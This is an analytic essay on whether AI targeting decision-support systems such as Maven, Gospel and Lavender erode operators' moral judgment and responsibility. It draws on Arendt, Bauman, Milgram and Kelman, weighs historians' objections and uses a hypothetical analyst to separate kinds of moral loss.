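# Moral distancing and bureaucratized killing among operators of AI targeting systems

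## What operators of AI targeting systems do, and what critics say it does to them

An AI targeting decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends military targets and leaves the decision to strike to people. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used such software in recent wars. Most of the debate is about whether it picks out the wrong people and how many bystanders die in the strikes. Some critics, including the political theorist Elke Schwarz, the military ethicist Neil Renic and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, also worry about its operators, meaning everyone who reviews, approves or acts on the output, from analysts to commanders. They argue that working through such a system weakens operators' moral judgment and their sense of responsibility for the deaths.

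Moral distancing is any process that makes a person who contributes to a killing feel less involved in it or less answerable for it. Bureaucratized killing is killing that an organization runs as office work, with divided tasks, fixed procedures and measured output. Both are older than computers, but critics contend that AI increases them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It need not contain AI. Some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Decision-support software instead gives information to a person. It may flag a vehicle in a video feed, forecast where enemy troops will move,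 or nominate a target.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it. The dispute about operators is over what happens between the software's output and that person's action.

The line between systems that leave the decision to an operator and systems that act without one can blur. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target it has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the setting and the rules of engagement can matter more than the hardware. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that many people take too much comfort from the distinction. They assume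 that a human who checks the output will correct its errors, so they underestimate how much a "mere tool" can shape the decision.

Three fielded systems come up repeatedly. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops, combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps for commanders and analysts. The Israeli military's Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Its Lavender system scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. These descriptions of the two Israeli systems come from Human Rights Watch (2024), which had no access to the software and relied on press reports, a book and a presentation by Israeli officers, and official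 statements. The Israeli military named Gospel in a 2023 article on its website, but has acknowledged a tool like Lavender only in very general terms, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

Such software is no longer only for specialists. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users, projecting from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* finds the same push for faster targeting in Europe, with far less attention to people and procedures than to technology.

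### The kill chain, stage by stage

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun condense it to four phases and Dorsey lists six, but in practice the steps overlap and loop back. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates the process through a fictional attack involving an analyst and a suspect named Christo. The story includes only technology that militaries already use. Its makers are critics of these systems and wrote a story in which the checks fail, so it illustrates a danger but doesn't show how common it is.

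Before anyone selects specific targets, commanders decide what the campaign is meant to achieve and what kinds of target would serve that aim. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI support at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though wargaming software may have some indirect influence.

The next step is finding possible targets. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video, and each detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. In the Airwars story, the software flags a disused community center where unmarked trucks come and go, registers a phone entering the area, and intercepts and translates a text message containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

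The next step is to establish who the person is and whether he is a lawful target. The software matches the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man, and scores him seven out of ten, the lowest score at which it classes someone as a member of the opposing army. The evidence supplied consists of social media posts, contacts and camera sightings near a base. With three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, the operator skips part of the file and confirms it, and the unit's command signs off. Accounts differ on how closely Israeli officers checked Lavender's real output. In reporting excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), the Israeli military maintained that its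 staff examine targets independently with high-ranking officers.

Once a target is confirmed, Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The law requires the most human judgment at about this stage. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can estimate blast radius and likely casualties, but it has no formula for "excessive", and Dorsey fears that the estimate will come to replace the judgment.

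A person gives the order to strike, and a Maven user can send it from the same screen. Until then, software may also track the target. An Israeli tool called Where's Daddy uses phone locations to alert operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home, according to reports that Human Rights Watch cites. After the strike, software helps assess the damage, and people decide whether the strike achieved its purpose and whether anyone needs to investigate who died.

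So a person makes the decision at every stage that matters legally, but the work leading up to it has changed. Analysts used to assemble the case for a target themselves, and now they often check one that software has put together. The software's defenders see this as a gain for human judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software gathers the data, people have more time to think, provided their commanders let them use the time that way.

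Newer software may take over part of the thinking too. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) examines agents built on large language models, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. In her example, a commander says that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent works out what to look for, directs the sensors, reconciles conflicting reports and returns a probable answer. The officer who approves that answer has contributed little of the initiative or interpretation behind it. Davidovic grants that nobody outside the militaries knows how far they have got with such agents, though in a January 2026 strategy the Pentagon promised agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

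### What the critics claim

Moral agency is the capacity to see what is morally at stake in an act, to judge it, and to act on that judgment. In targeting, it involves more than getting the facts and the law right. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that correctly identifies enemy combatants as legitimate targets but does not detect reasons to doubt whether anyone should attack them. The standard example in military ethics is the "naked soldier", an enemy caught bathing or undressed. Some soldiers have found that they could not shoot such an enemy, even though the law permits it.

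The critics claim that using the system weakens this capacity in the operator, even when a person approves every strike. Schwarz and Renic first made the claim about autonomous weapons. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) wrote that autonomous violence "erodes the moral agency of those who kill", drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how restraints on violence weaken. They later extended the argument to Gospel in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, writing that the people who still approve its targets are not a sufficient safeguard and that their moral agency is "also at risk". In an interview with Whittaker, in *Elke Schwartz*, Schwarz granted that Gospel and Lavender are not autonomous weapons but said they still "marginalise human agency".

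"At risk" is rightly weaker than "erodes", because an argument about people who supervise a weapon does not automatically hold for people who must give approval before anything happens. The claim is also comparative. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that soldiers without such software often judge badly, so the critics need to show that the same people would keep more of their moral agency if they did the same work without it.

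The critics' claim can refer to four different losses. An operator may lose the capacity for moral judgment, or keep it but have no opportunity to use it. She may feel less responsible for a death. Or she may be less accountable for it, meaning that nobody will require her to explain the act and bear the consequences.

In a hypothetical case, software recommends a target to an analyst named Mara. The man has been in regular contact with known fighters and will be at a certain house this evening. His file includes a message telling his brother that he wants to leave the group and is looking for a way to surrender. Mara approves the strike, and a missile kills him.

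Suppose an operator has an hour, the complete file and full authority to refuse. Her name is on the approval, she expects to answer for it, and she lies awake over it. But she has read thousands of files, and she didn't see the message to the brother as a reason to wait, though it would have stopped her in her first month. She has lost only her capacity for judgment, or part of it.

Suppose the message did strike her and she wanted to wait a day. The recommendation expires in two minutes, and to reject it she must pick a reason from a menu that lists only identification errors. She sees clearly what is at stake but can do almost nothing about it. She still feels responsible, and an inquiry could still call her to testify.

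Suppose Mara has enough time and uses it well. She asks for more intelligence, learns that the message was a ruse and that the man is about to attack a market, and approves the strike for good reasons. Driving home, she thinks that the software found the man and a pilot killed him. Her judgment was sound and her name is in the log, but she feels less responsible for the death.

In a last version, Mara judges just as carefully and feels that she caused the death, but the log records a unit number instead of her name, and the unit deletes the log after thirty days. She would answer for the strike if anyone asked, but no one can ask her.

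Only capacity and room are parts of moral agency in the strict sense. A person can feel little and still judge well, or feel guilty about something she had no power to prevent. A finding about one loss is therefore easily mistaken for a finding about another. In September 2026 witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress that AI can shape the decision to strike while leaving the individual formally responsible for it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, which is a loss of room but leaves formal accountability unchanged. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of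 war, insists that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must determine whether the attacks are lawful and remain accountable for doing so. Its position covers who should be accountable. Psychologists can study whether those people feel accountable by measuring something close to it, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action.

The losses may well reinforce one another. An analyst who never gets to use their judgment could get worse at judging, and one whom nobody will question could stop feeling responsible. Each of these is a further causal claim that needs its own evidence.

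### Wronged targets and the responsibility gap

Critics of military AI often make two other charges alongside this one, and both can be true when the claim about operators is false.

One criticism is that the system wrongs the person it targets. The jurist Christof Heyns objected that someone facing an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is only a machine on the other side. With decision support there is a human on the other side again, so the objection must shift to whether that person is paying attention. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) finds two principles in this literature: that nobody may reduce persons to objects of calculation, and that decisions about fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. Both principles describe something owed to the target, even the one about deliberation. The critics' claim about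 Mara is about what happens to her, and it could hold even if the man she approves as a target is a combatant whom she may kill without wronging him.

The other charge is that nobody is to blame when the machine errs. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control, so it seems unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if one kills soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers can reply that they built it to act beyond their instructions, and its commander can reply that he neither ordered nor could have predicted the attack. Punishing the machine, he added, makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for an unjustified killing. Opponents such as Deane Baker and Kevin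 Jon Heller, whom Renic and Schwarz discuss, argue that the weapon decides nothing and that the decision always belongs to the people who field it.

With decision support, a person approves the strike, but this may not close the responsibility gap, because an approver who had no means of discovering the error has a fair excuse. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same commission that it can be difficult to reconstruct how more complex systems arrived at a recommendation. People may also be tempted to claim this excuse when they don't deserve it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones* borrows the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. There is no responsibility gap in such a case, because somebody is to blame and is hiding it.

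The moral distancing that critics describe can occur without any error, whereas a responsibility gap can open only when something goes wrong. An operator could review an entirely accurate file on a lawful target and still have stopped noticing personal details in it, such as a message to the man's brother.

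## Arendt and Bauman on how organizations make killing ordinary work

Critics of AI targeting systems draw largely on two accounts of the Nazi state for the idea that a person can help to kill without noticing the moral significance of the act. Hannah Arendt, a Jewish political theorist who fled Germany in 1933, asked what was missing in the mind of an official who organized mass murder. Zygmunt Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist, asked how an organization gets ordinary people to take part in such murder. Their answers differ, and historians have since undermined parts of both.

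### Eichmann and the failure to think

Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who arranged the transport of Jews from across Europe to ghettos and death camps. Israeli agents seized him in Argentina in 1960, a court in Jerusalem tried him the next year, and Israel hanged him in 1962. Arendt covered the trial for The New Yorker and turned her articles into *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). She saw him as a man who talked in stock phrases and worried about his career, not as the perverted sadist the prosecutor described.

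Arendt's main evidence was the way Eichmann spoke of his victims. In Vienna in 1938 he ran an office that forced Jews to emigrate. Applicants needed many papers, and the first had usually expired before they could get the last, so he put all the officials under one roof and ran the process like an assembly line. Jewish leaders from Berlin who visited compared it to a flour mill. A man went in with a shop or a bank account and came out with no money, no rights and a passport stating that he had to leave within two weeks. In eight months 45,000 Jews left Austria, compared with at most 19,000 who left Germany. More than twenty years later Eichmann still called this a joint effort, claiming that the Jews wanted to leave, the Nazis wanted them gone, and he had done justice to both.

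Eichmann also described visiting Auschwitz to see Storfer, a Jewish official from Vienna with whom he had worked for years. He said that he couldn't get Storfer released but had arranged for him to sweep gravel paths instead of doing heavy labor, and that being able to talk with him had been a great joy. Storfer was dead six weeks later. Eichmann told this story to Avner Less, a German-Jewish police captain, to whom he also complained at length that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel.

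Arendt concluded that Eichmann could not think "from the standpoint of somebody else". She called this thoughtlessness and distinguished it from stupidity, since he was a capable organizer and negotiator. She also granted that in principle he knew quite well what was going on. *Arendt and the Trial of Adolf Eichmann* describes his thoughtlessness as a failure "to follow the path of the bullet", a phrase from the literary scholar Elaine Scarry.

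If people can be thoughtless in Arendt's sense while knowing the facts, giving them more facts will not necessarily make them think. Mara, the analyst with an hour and a complete file, read the message to the brother and still saw no reason to wait.

In a 1964 essay, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (republished in 2023), Arendt looked at the few Germans who had refused to take part. They had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves afterward. Arendt described this kind of thinking as a silent dialogue between "me and myself". The people who refused were no better educated than the others and had no firmer principles. Respectable people with firm principles were often the first to give way, because they had learned to apply rules and could exchange one set for another overnight. Arendt trusted habitual doubters more than people who held firmly to norms.

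Eichmann was good at following rules. His directives told officials to avoid "unnecessary hardships", and he saw nothing odd in using that phrase for people on their way to be killed. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered a stop to the deportations in the autumn of 1944, Eichmann thought the order to stop was the unlawful one. Following a procedure carefully is therefore poor evidence that someone has judged the act itself.

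### Rule by nobody, and the cog's excuse

Eichmann's lawyer called him a tiny cog. Arendt agreed that bureaucracies turn people into cogs. She denied that this was any defense.

In *On Violence* (1969), Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because many offices each handle part of a matter, and no king, elite or majority is responsible for the result. Political thinkers have traditionally used the word tyranny for a government that need not account for itself. By that standard, she reasoned, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, since there is no one left to ask. In her essay for The New York Review of Books, she wrote that people who live under a fully developed bureaucracy have nobody to argue with and nobody to hear their grievances. Accountability is lost in the same way when a log records a unit number instead of a person's name.

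Arendt's refusal to excuse the cog depends on separating the question of how a regime works from the question of whether a person is guilty. Explaining a regime requires treating its officials as replaceable parts, and Arendt conceded that in this context the defendants' usual plea is true, since somebody else could and would have done the job if one man had refused. But a court tries a person, so when he says that he was only a cog, the judges ask why he became one and remained one. In her book on Eichmann, Arendt compared a defendant who makes this plea to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit the day's offenses. She still let the system count as a circumstance, as a court takes a thief's poverty into account without excusing the theft.

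Arendt also wanted to drop the word "obedience". She argued that a child obeys because it is helpless, but an adult who carries out an order is supporting the person who gave it, who could do nothing without such support. She therefore thought officials should be asked, "Why did you support?" On this view, an operator's approval is an act even when someone else has chosen the target and a third person fires.

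Many German officials said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Arendt replied that people who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. The persecution of the Jews had advanced by small measures, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse. An officer makes the same argument when he keeps approving doubtful targets because a less careful colleague would otherwise replace him, though he may well be right about the colleague.

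Arendt's position can seem too hard on people whom an organization has trained not to think. It is easier to defend when applied to Eichmann, who had years to reflect, than to an operator who has two minutes and an incomplete file. Arendt did accept powerlessness as an excuse, but she had in mind people who had withdrawn from public life rather than continued to do the work.

### Bauman's four steps

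In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), Bauman criticized sociologists for treating the Holocaust as a failure of civilization, in which savage impulses escaped social control. He argued that its ingredients, including the railways, the chemical industry and the offices, were normal products of modern society. He thought most of the people involved were normal too, and cited an estimate that at most 10 percent of SS men were abnormal by clinical criteria. He also cited the historian Raul Hilberg's finding that the authorities used whatever staff they had, so any member of the Order Police could guard a ghetto and any finance expert from the right department could serve in a death camp.

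Bauman followed the historians who thought the extermination plan itself grew out of office work. On their account, Hitler set the aim of getting rid of the Jews without saying how. Officials tried forced emigration, then a reservation in occupied Poland, and Eichmann spent a year on a scheme to ship Jews to Madagascar. As Germany conquered more territory, each solution became too small, and officials eventually chose extermination as the most feasible means. Specialists kept producing measures because that was their job. In 1942, with mass murder already under way, they issued decrees forbidding German Jews to keep pets or to have Aryan barbers cut their hair.

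That might explain how officials arrived at murder, but not how they brought themselves to take part. Bauman borrowed Arendt's phrase "animal pity" for what normal people feel in the presence of suffering and asked how the organization overcame it. He developed a four-step answer across the book, drawing partly on Kelman.

First, the organization divides the task. One clerk draws up a timetable and another orders supplies, and neither does anything that looks like killing. In Bauman's example from the Vietnam War, workers at a chemical plant make one ingredient of napalm and would hardly think of themselves as burning children.

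Each worker then answers for the quality of a contribution instead of its result. Bauman called this the replacement of moral responsibility by technical responsibility. A railway timetable, for example, is judged by whether the trains run on time, regardless of who is in them. Doing such work well can also feel like a moral achievement. Bauman quoted the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a civil servant's honor lay in conscientiously carrying out an order even when he thought it wrong, while his superior took responsibility. Otto Ohlendorf commanded one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews in the occupied Soviet Union. At Nuremberg he said that he had surrendered his moral conscience to the fact that he was a soldier, and "a cog in a relatively low position of a great machine".

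Organizations also keep victims out of sight of the people who help kill them. A bomber crew is too far away to see the people below, and an official whose paperwork deals with quotas, cargo and costs need never picture a person. Bauman thought this separation was decisive because he believed that moral responsibility begins with the nearness of another human being. In his view, people do not need society to teach them pity, and an organization can stifle that pity by keeping people apart.

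By the end, the act seems morally neutral. Bauman called this adiaphorization, from a Greek term that church authorities used for matters on which doctrine was indifferent. He set out the idea in a 1990 lecture, when he received the Amalfi Prize for the book. People judge an adiaphorized act only by whether it was efficient and followed procedure. They can take part in killing without thinking it good, because the question of whether it is good or bad does not come up at work.

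Bauman argued that nothing in bureaucracy's rules can prevent genocide, because an organization can coordinate decent people in pursuit of any aim, including an immoral one. He did not claim that bureaucracy must lead to genocide. His thesis is weaker than the one some readers have taken from the book, and more plausible, but it leaves much unexplained, since most bureaucracies never kill anybody.

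Bauman later applied the idea to remote warfare. In *Liquid Surveillance* (2013), a book of conversations with the sociologist David Lyon, he described drones that would stay out of sight while exposing everyone below them. Criminologia's review of the book notes that Bauman and others had used the term adiaphorization for the moral distancing that drones allow. Lyon extended it to surveillance. A system assembles scattered records into a "data double", a digital stand-in for a person, and officials tend to trust the double more than the person's own story. An official can treat someone as a collection of records even when they are face to face.

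### Milgram's experiments on distance

In his third step, Bauman claims that people find it easier to hurt someone the further away that person is. Psychologists can test this claim, and Bauman relied on Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s for evidence.

Milgram advertised for volunteers for a study of memory. Each volunteer played the "teacher" and read word pairs to a "learner", who was secretly working for Milgram. For every mistake, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches, labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat gave set prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

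In one series Milgram varied how close the learner was. Forty people took part in each version.

| Version | What the teacher saw and heard | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Learner in another room; he pounded on the wall at 300 volts, then fell silent | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice | Learner in another room; his protests came through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | Learner a few feet away, visible and audible | 16 of 40 (40%) |
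| Touch | Teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Obedience fell as the learner came closer, as Bauman expected, but hearing the learner's protests reduced it by only one person. The large drop came when the learner was in the room. Nearly a third of the volunteers still obeyed to the end when they had to hold the protesting man's hand to the plate.

Two other variations also suited Bauman's argument. In one, the volunteer did a secondary task while somebody else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. This result supports his point about divided work more directly than the distance series does. In the other, two experimenters openly disagreed about whether to go on, and none of the 20 volunteers continued to the maximum. Bauman concluded that disagreement among those in authority is one of the best protections for individual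 conscience.

Milgram explained the results by an "agentic state", in which a person comes to see himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that volunteers continued when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. Responses to the experimenter's prompts are evidence for this. Only the fourth prompt, "You have no other choice", is plainly an order, and when the psychologist Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in the 2000s, nobody who heard it carried on. People were more likely to continue when told that the experiment required it. In comments they later sent to Yale, many of Milgram's volunteers said they were glad to have helped an important study.

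In Milgram's obedience experiments, moving the learner into the teacher's room made his pain more vivid, but it also changed who was grouped with whom. In the remote version, the teacher sat with the experimenter and the learner was shut out. Milgram listed this grouping among several possible explanations for why obedience fell as the learner came closer, but his data cannot separate them. The results also call for caution because the journalist Gina Perry found in the archives that some volunteers doubted the shocks were real and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

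The newer explanation is closer to Arendt than to Milgram. The American Interest (2014) points out that Milgram thought obedience within a bureaucracy reduced responsibility, while Arendt disagreed and held that obedience and support were the same thing. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the volunteers who continued were supporters of a cause, at least during the experiment.

### What historians have disputed

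The most damaging evidence against Arendt's portrait of Eichmann comes from Argentina, where in 1957 he recorded long conversations with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man, in front of a circle of sympathizers. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied the transcripts and his other writings from exile and found a convinced and articulate Nazi. He told the group that he would have been satisfied only if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. Stangneth infers that the dull functionary he appeared to be at his trial was a role he had prepared. The American Interest quotes her conclusion that, given these documents, Arendt's claim that he was unable to think "seems insupportable".

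Arendt had seen only part of this material, but her own book contains some facts that are awkward for her account. Eichmann said in the last days of the war that he would jump into his grave laughing because he had five million deaths on his conscience. He had hoped for a post in the Einsatzgruppen. He despised colleagues who worked only by regulations and orders as "office drudges", which is roughly how his lawyer wanted to present him. Arendt dismissed the remark about his grave as bragging, as did a defense witness who had known him in Hungary. That is a reasonable reading of one remark, but it is much harder to read years of consistent talk that way.

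Eichmann's colleagues do not fit the picture either. The Israeli historian Yaacov Lozowick went through the records of his department and found officials who understood the purpose of their work and showed initiative in pursuing it.

So Arendt was wrong to claim that Eichmann had no motive beyond his own advancement. Her concept of thoughtlessness is easier to defend, because a fanatic can also be unable to see anything from his victim's standpoint, and his conviction may even help him avoid looking. Christopher Browning, a historian of the perpetrators, considers her idea valuable for understanding many of them but mistaken about Eichmann. Her argument about cogs and support does not depend on Eichmann's character and, if anything, is stronger against a man who believed in the cause.

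Historians object to Bauman's account because much of the killing happened at close range. Of nearly six million Jewish victims, around two million died in mass shootings, often at the edge of a pit near their homes. Browning's *Ordinary Men* follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose nearly 500 members were mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander, visibly upset, told them to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The others walked their victims into the forest one by one and killed about 1,500 people that day. Some dropped out after the shooting began, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those who had to shoot continued. He attributes this more to loyalty to comrades and the fear of looking weak than to paperwork. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied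 the same battalion, attributed it to hatred of Jews.

Men killed victims they could see and touch, so distance cannot be necessary for killing. Ohlendorf's case therefore fits Bauman's account poorly. He described himself as a cog, yet he commanded a unit that shot people at close range. Apparently discipline can make people stop judging even when the victim is in plain view.

Bauman addressed the shootings, noting that SS leaders found the method inefficient and bad for the shooters' morale. He saw the gas vans and gas chambers as a search for ways to separate killers from victims. The history of Battalion 101 partly supports him. Many of its men were sick or drunk after Józefów, and their officers later relied more on auxiliaries from the occupied Soviet territories to do the shooting, while the Germans cleared ghettos and guarded trains. The battalion's men found that work much easier.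 This supports a narrower version of Bauman's argument, that distance and divided work make taking part easier for people who would otherwise find it hard to bear. It doesn't show how many people need distance or divided work to take part, and most of the men at Józefów did so without either.

Bauman's account of how the Nazis decided on extermination has held up less well. Few historians now think the decision emerged mainly from officials solving technical problems. Most give more weight to ideology, the war against the Soviet Union, and local commanders who anticipated what Hitler wanted. Officials could arrive at murder as a "solution" by calculation only if they already saw a people's existence as a problem.

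### What they would expect of an operator

Neither Arendt, who died in 1975, nor Bauman, who died in January 2017, wrote about AI targeting decision-support systems. Any prediction about these systems has to be inferred from their arguments. Arendt came nearest in a remark about "robot soldiers". She thought that every government, however violent, needs people to carry out its orders, and that only robot soldiers could remove this dependence, by allowing one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased. Decision-support software does not remove it, because a strike still needs someone's support.

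On Arendt's account, Mara's approval is therefore her own act. Arendt would want to know whether Mara can say in her own words what the approval will mean for the man in the house and the people with him. If Mara can say only that the score exceeded the threshold, she is talking like Eichmann, however accurate the score is. Arendt would also expect operators in the same unit with the same software to differ, because in her experience both those who thought and those who did not came from every class and level of education. She would not accept the machine's recommendation as an excuse. She would treat the short deadline and the missing pages as mitigating circumstances, which might count for a great deal in a bad enough case.

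Bauman would expect the arrangement of the work to matter more than differences between individuals. If the same conscientious analyst were given a narrower task, a score instead of an account of the target, and a daily quota of files to review, she should ask moral questions less often. She would take pride in clearing the queue accurately. He would expect recruiting more thoughtful analysts to help little. Letting analysts follow a case to its end, or having their superiors disagree in front of them, would help more.

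Researchers can test these expectations against each other. If Arendt is right, some operators will keep raising moral doubts under almost any setup, and it should be possible to find out what distinguishes them. If Bauman is right, the number of doubts should rise and fall with the setup, whoever is on shift. Both could be partly right. Haslam and Reicher's work suggests that operators who believe strongly in the war may approve targets readily while fully aware of what they are doing, a possibility neither Arendt nor Bauman stressed. Better screens and longer deadlines would do little to change how those operators decide.

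These accounts apply to AI targeting only as descriptions of how people work. Renic and Schwarz, who use the Nazi case in their argument about autonomous weapons, say they draw no moral equivalence. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal. Nazi killing and AI targeting differ greatly. The Nazis set out to murder people who threatened nobody, and Arendt insisted that the program had nothing to do with the war except that Hitler used the war as cover. An operator of a targeting system may be helping to stop an attack by a combatant whom her side may lawfully kill. Eichmann's state had also made murder the law, whereas the laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians and support a soldier who refuses an unlawful order.

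The comparison also doesn't show how often the mechanism does harm. Divided tasks, fixed procedures and professional detachment save lives in hospitals and air traffic control. Finding them in a targeting cell is a reason to look at what its operators no longer notice, but it doesn't show that they have approved a strike they should have refused.

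## Kelman's three processes and their application to AI targeting

Bauman took part of his account from the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, whose work is also the main source for Renic and Schwarz's claim about operators. In a 1973 article on mass violence, Kelman asked what weakens the restraints that normally stop people from killing, rather than the usual question of what drives them to kill. He named three processes: authorization, routinization and dehumanization.

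Kelman developed the account with V. Lee Hamilton. In *The My Lai Massacre* (1989), they argue that most participants in massacres are not sadists and that hatred is seldom the main cause. One of their examples is Arendt's Eichmann, who supposedly felt no passionate hatred of Jews. Historians have since read statements he made in Argentina that contradict this, so he is now a poor example, but the account doesn't depend on him.

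### How restraints weaken

Kelman wanted to explain what he called sanctioned massacres, in which soldiers or paramilitaries kill defenseless civilians during an official campaign. On March 16, 1968, an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Commanders had said at briefings that only enemy fighters would be there after seven in the morning, because the innocent would all be at the market. The soldiers found old men, women and children, and killed hundreds of them. Lieutenant William Calley, who ordered mass shootings and took part in them, was the only person convicted.

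Authorization occurs when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or tacitly permits violence. People then ask what their role requires of them instead of whether the act is right. They still feel moral obligations, but the main one is to obey. Because they think they have no choice, they feel little responsibility for the result. Nobody has established whether Calley's captain told him to kill the villagers, but Kelman and Hamilton argue that Calley had reason to think his superiors expected it.

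Routinization makes it easier for people to continue once they have started. An organization breaks the work into small, regular steps, which leaves fewer decisions that might lead someone to raise a moral question. The details of the job also draw attention away from its meaning. People in different offices reassure one another by carrying on, because the work looks normal when everyone is processing papers and exchanging memos. Kelman and Hamilton thought people could avoid the meaning of their work more easily at a desk or in the cockpit of a bomber than on the ground.

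Dehumanization excludes victims from the people to whom moral rules apply. Kelman argues that we see someone as fully human when we grant him identity, as an individual who makes his own choices, and community, as a member of a network of people who care about each other. When we see people only as members of a category, we can lose sight of both. Calley told his court-martial that he had not thought in terms of men, women and children, and that "they were all classified the same."

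Kelman held that perpetrators lose some of their humanity too. A man who obeys without question and works by routine no longer acts on his own values or view of the consequences. In a passage that Renic and Schwarz quote, Kelman wrote that such a man "becomes alienated within his task". This part of the theory is closest to the critics' claim about operators, because it describes a loss of moral agency in the killer and attributes that loss more to his situation than to his character.

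The three processes would affect Mara, the analyst whose file includes the message to the brother, in different ways. With authorization, if her commander has set the score at which a man becomes a target, she may approve the strike and feel that the commander made the decision. With routinization, if the file is one of forty and the form has no field for doubts, she may never ask whether to wait. With dehumanization, if she sees the man only as a member of a category, she may have plenty of time to read the message and still not recognize it as a reason to wait.

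Kelman did not think any of this excused the perpetrator. After American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Kelman (2005), in *The policy context of torture*, proposed asking "who is responsible for what?" instead of "who is responsible?" Torturers are responsible for what they do to prisoners, and their superiors for the policies and atmosphere that led to it. He found all three processes in torture, where the perpetrator is in physical contact with the victim, so they do not require the distance that Bauman thought decisive.

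### The argument of *Crimes of Dispassion*

Renic and Schwarz begin their 2023 article with a letter that the philosopher Günther Anders wrote in 1959 to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot who had played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology now lets people contribute, "like screws in a machine", to acts whose effects they cannot imagine and would not approve if they could. Eatherly's own case fits this fear poorly, because he felt immense guilt about his part in the bombing and became a psychiatric patient.

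The article is a reply to people who think autonomous weapons could make war more humane. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, has argued that a machine can do without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgment. Renic and Schwarz agree that rage, fear and hatred have caused many atrocities. They answer that some of the most destructive killing in history has been cold and systematic, and that replacing emotional soldiers with machines makes this second kind more likely. (They have since argued with the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller about the place of "the human" in such criticism, in Schwarz and Renic's *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) and Heller's *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).)

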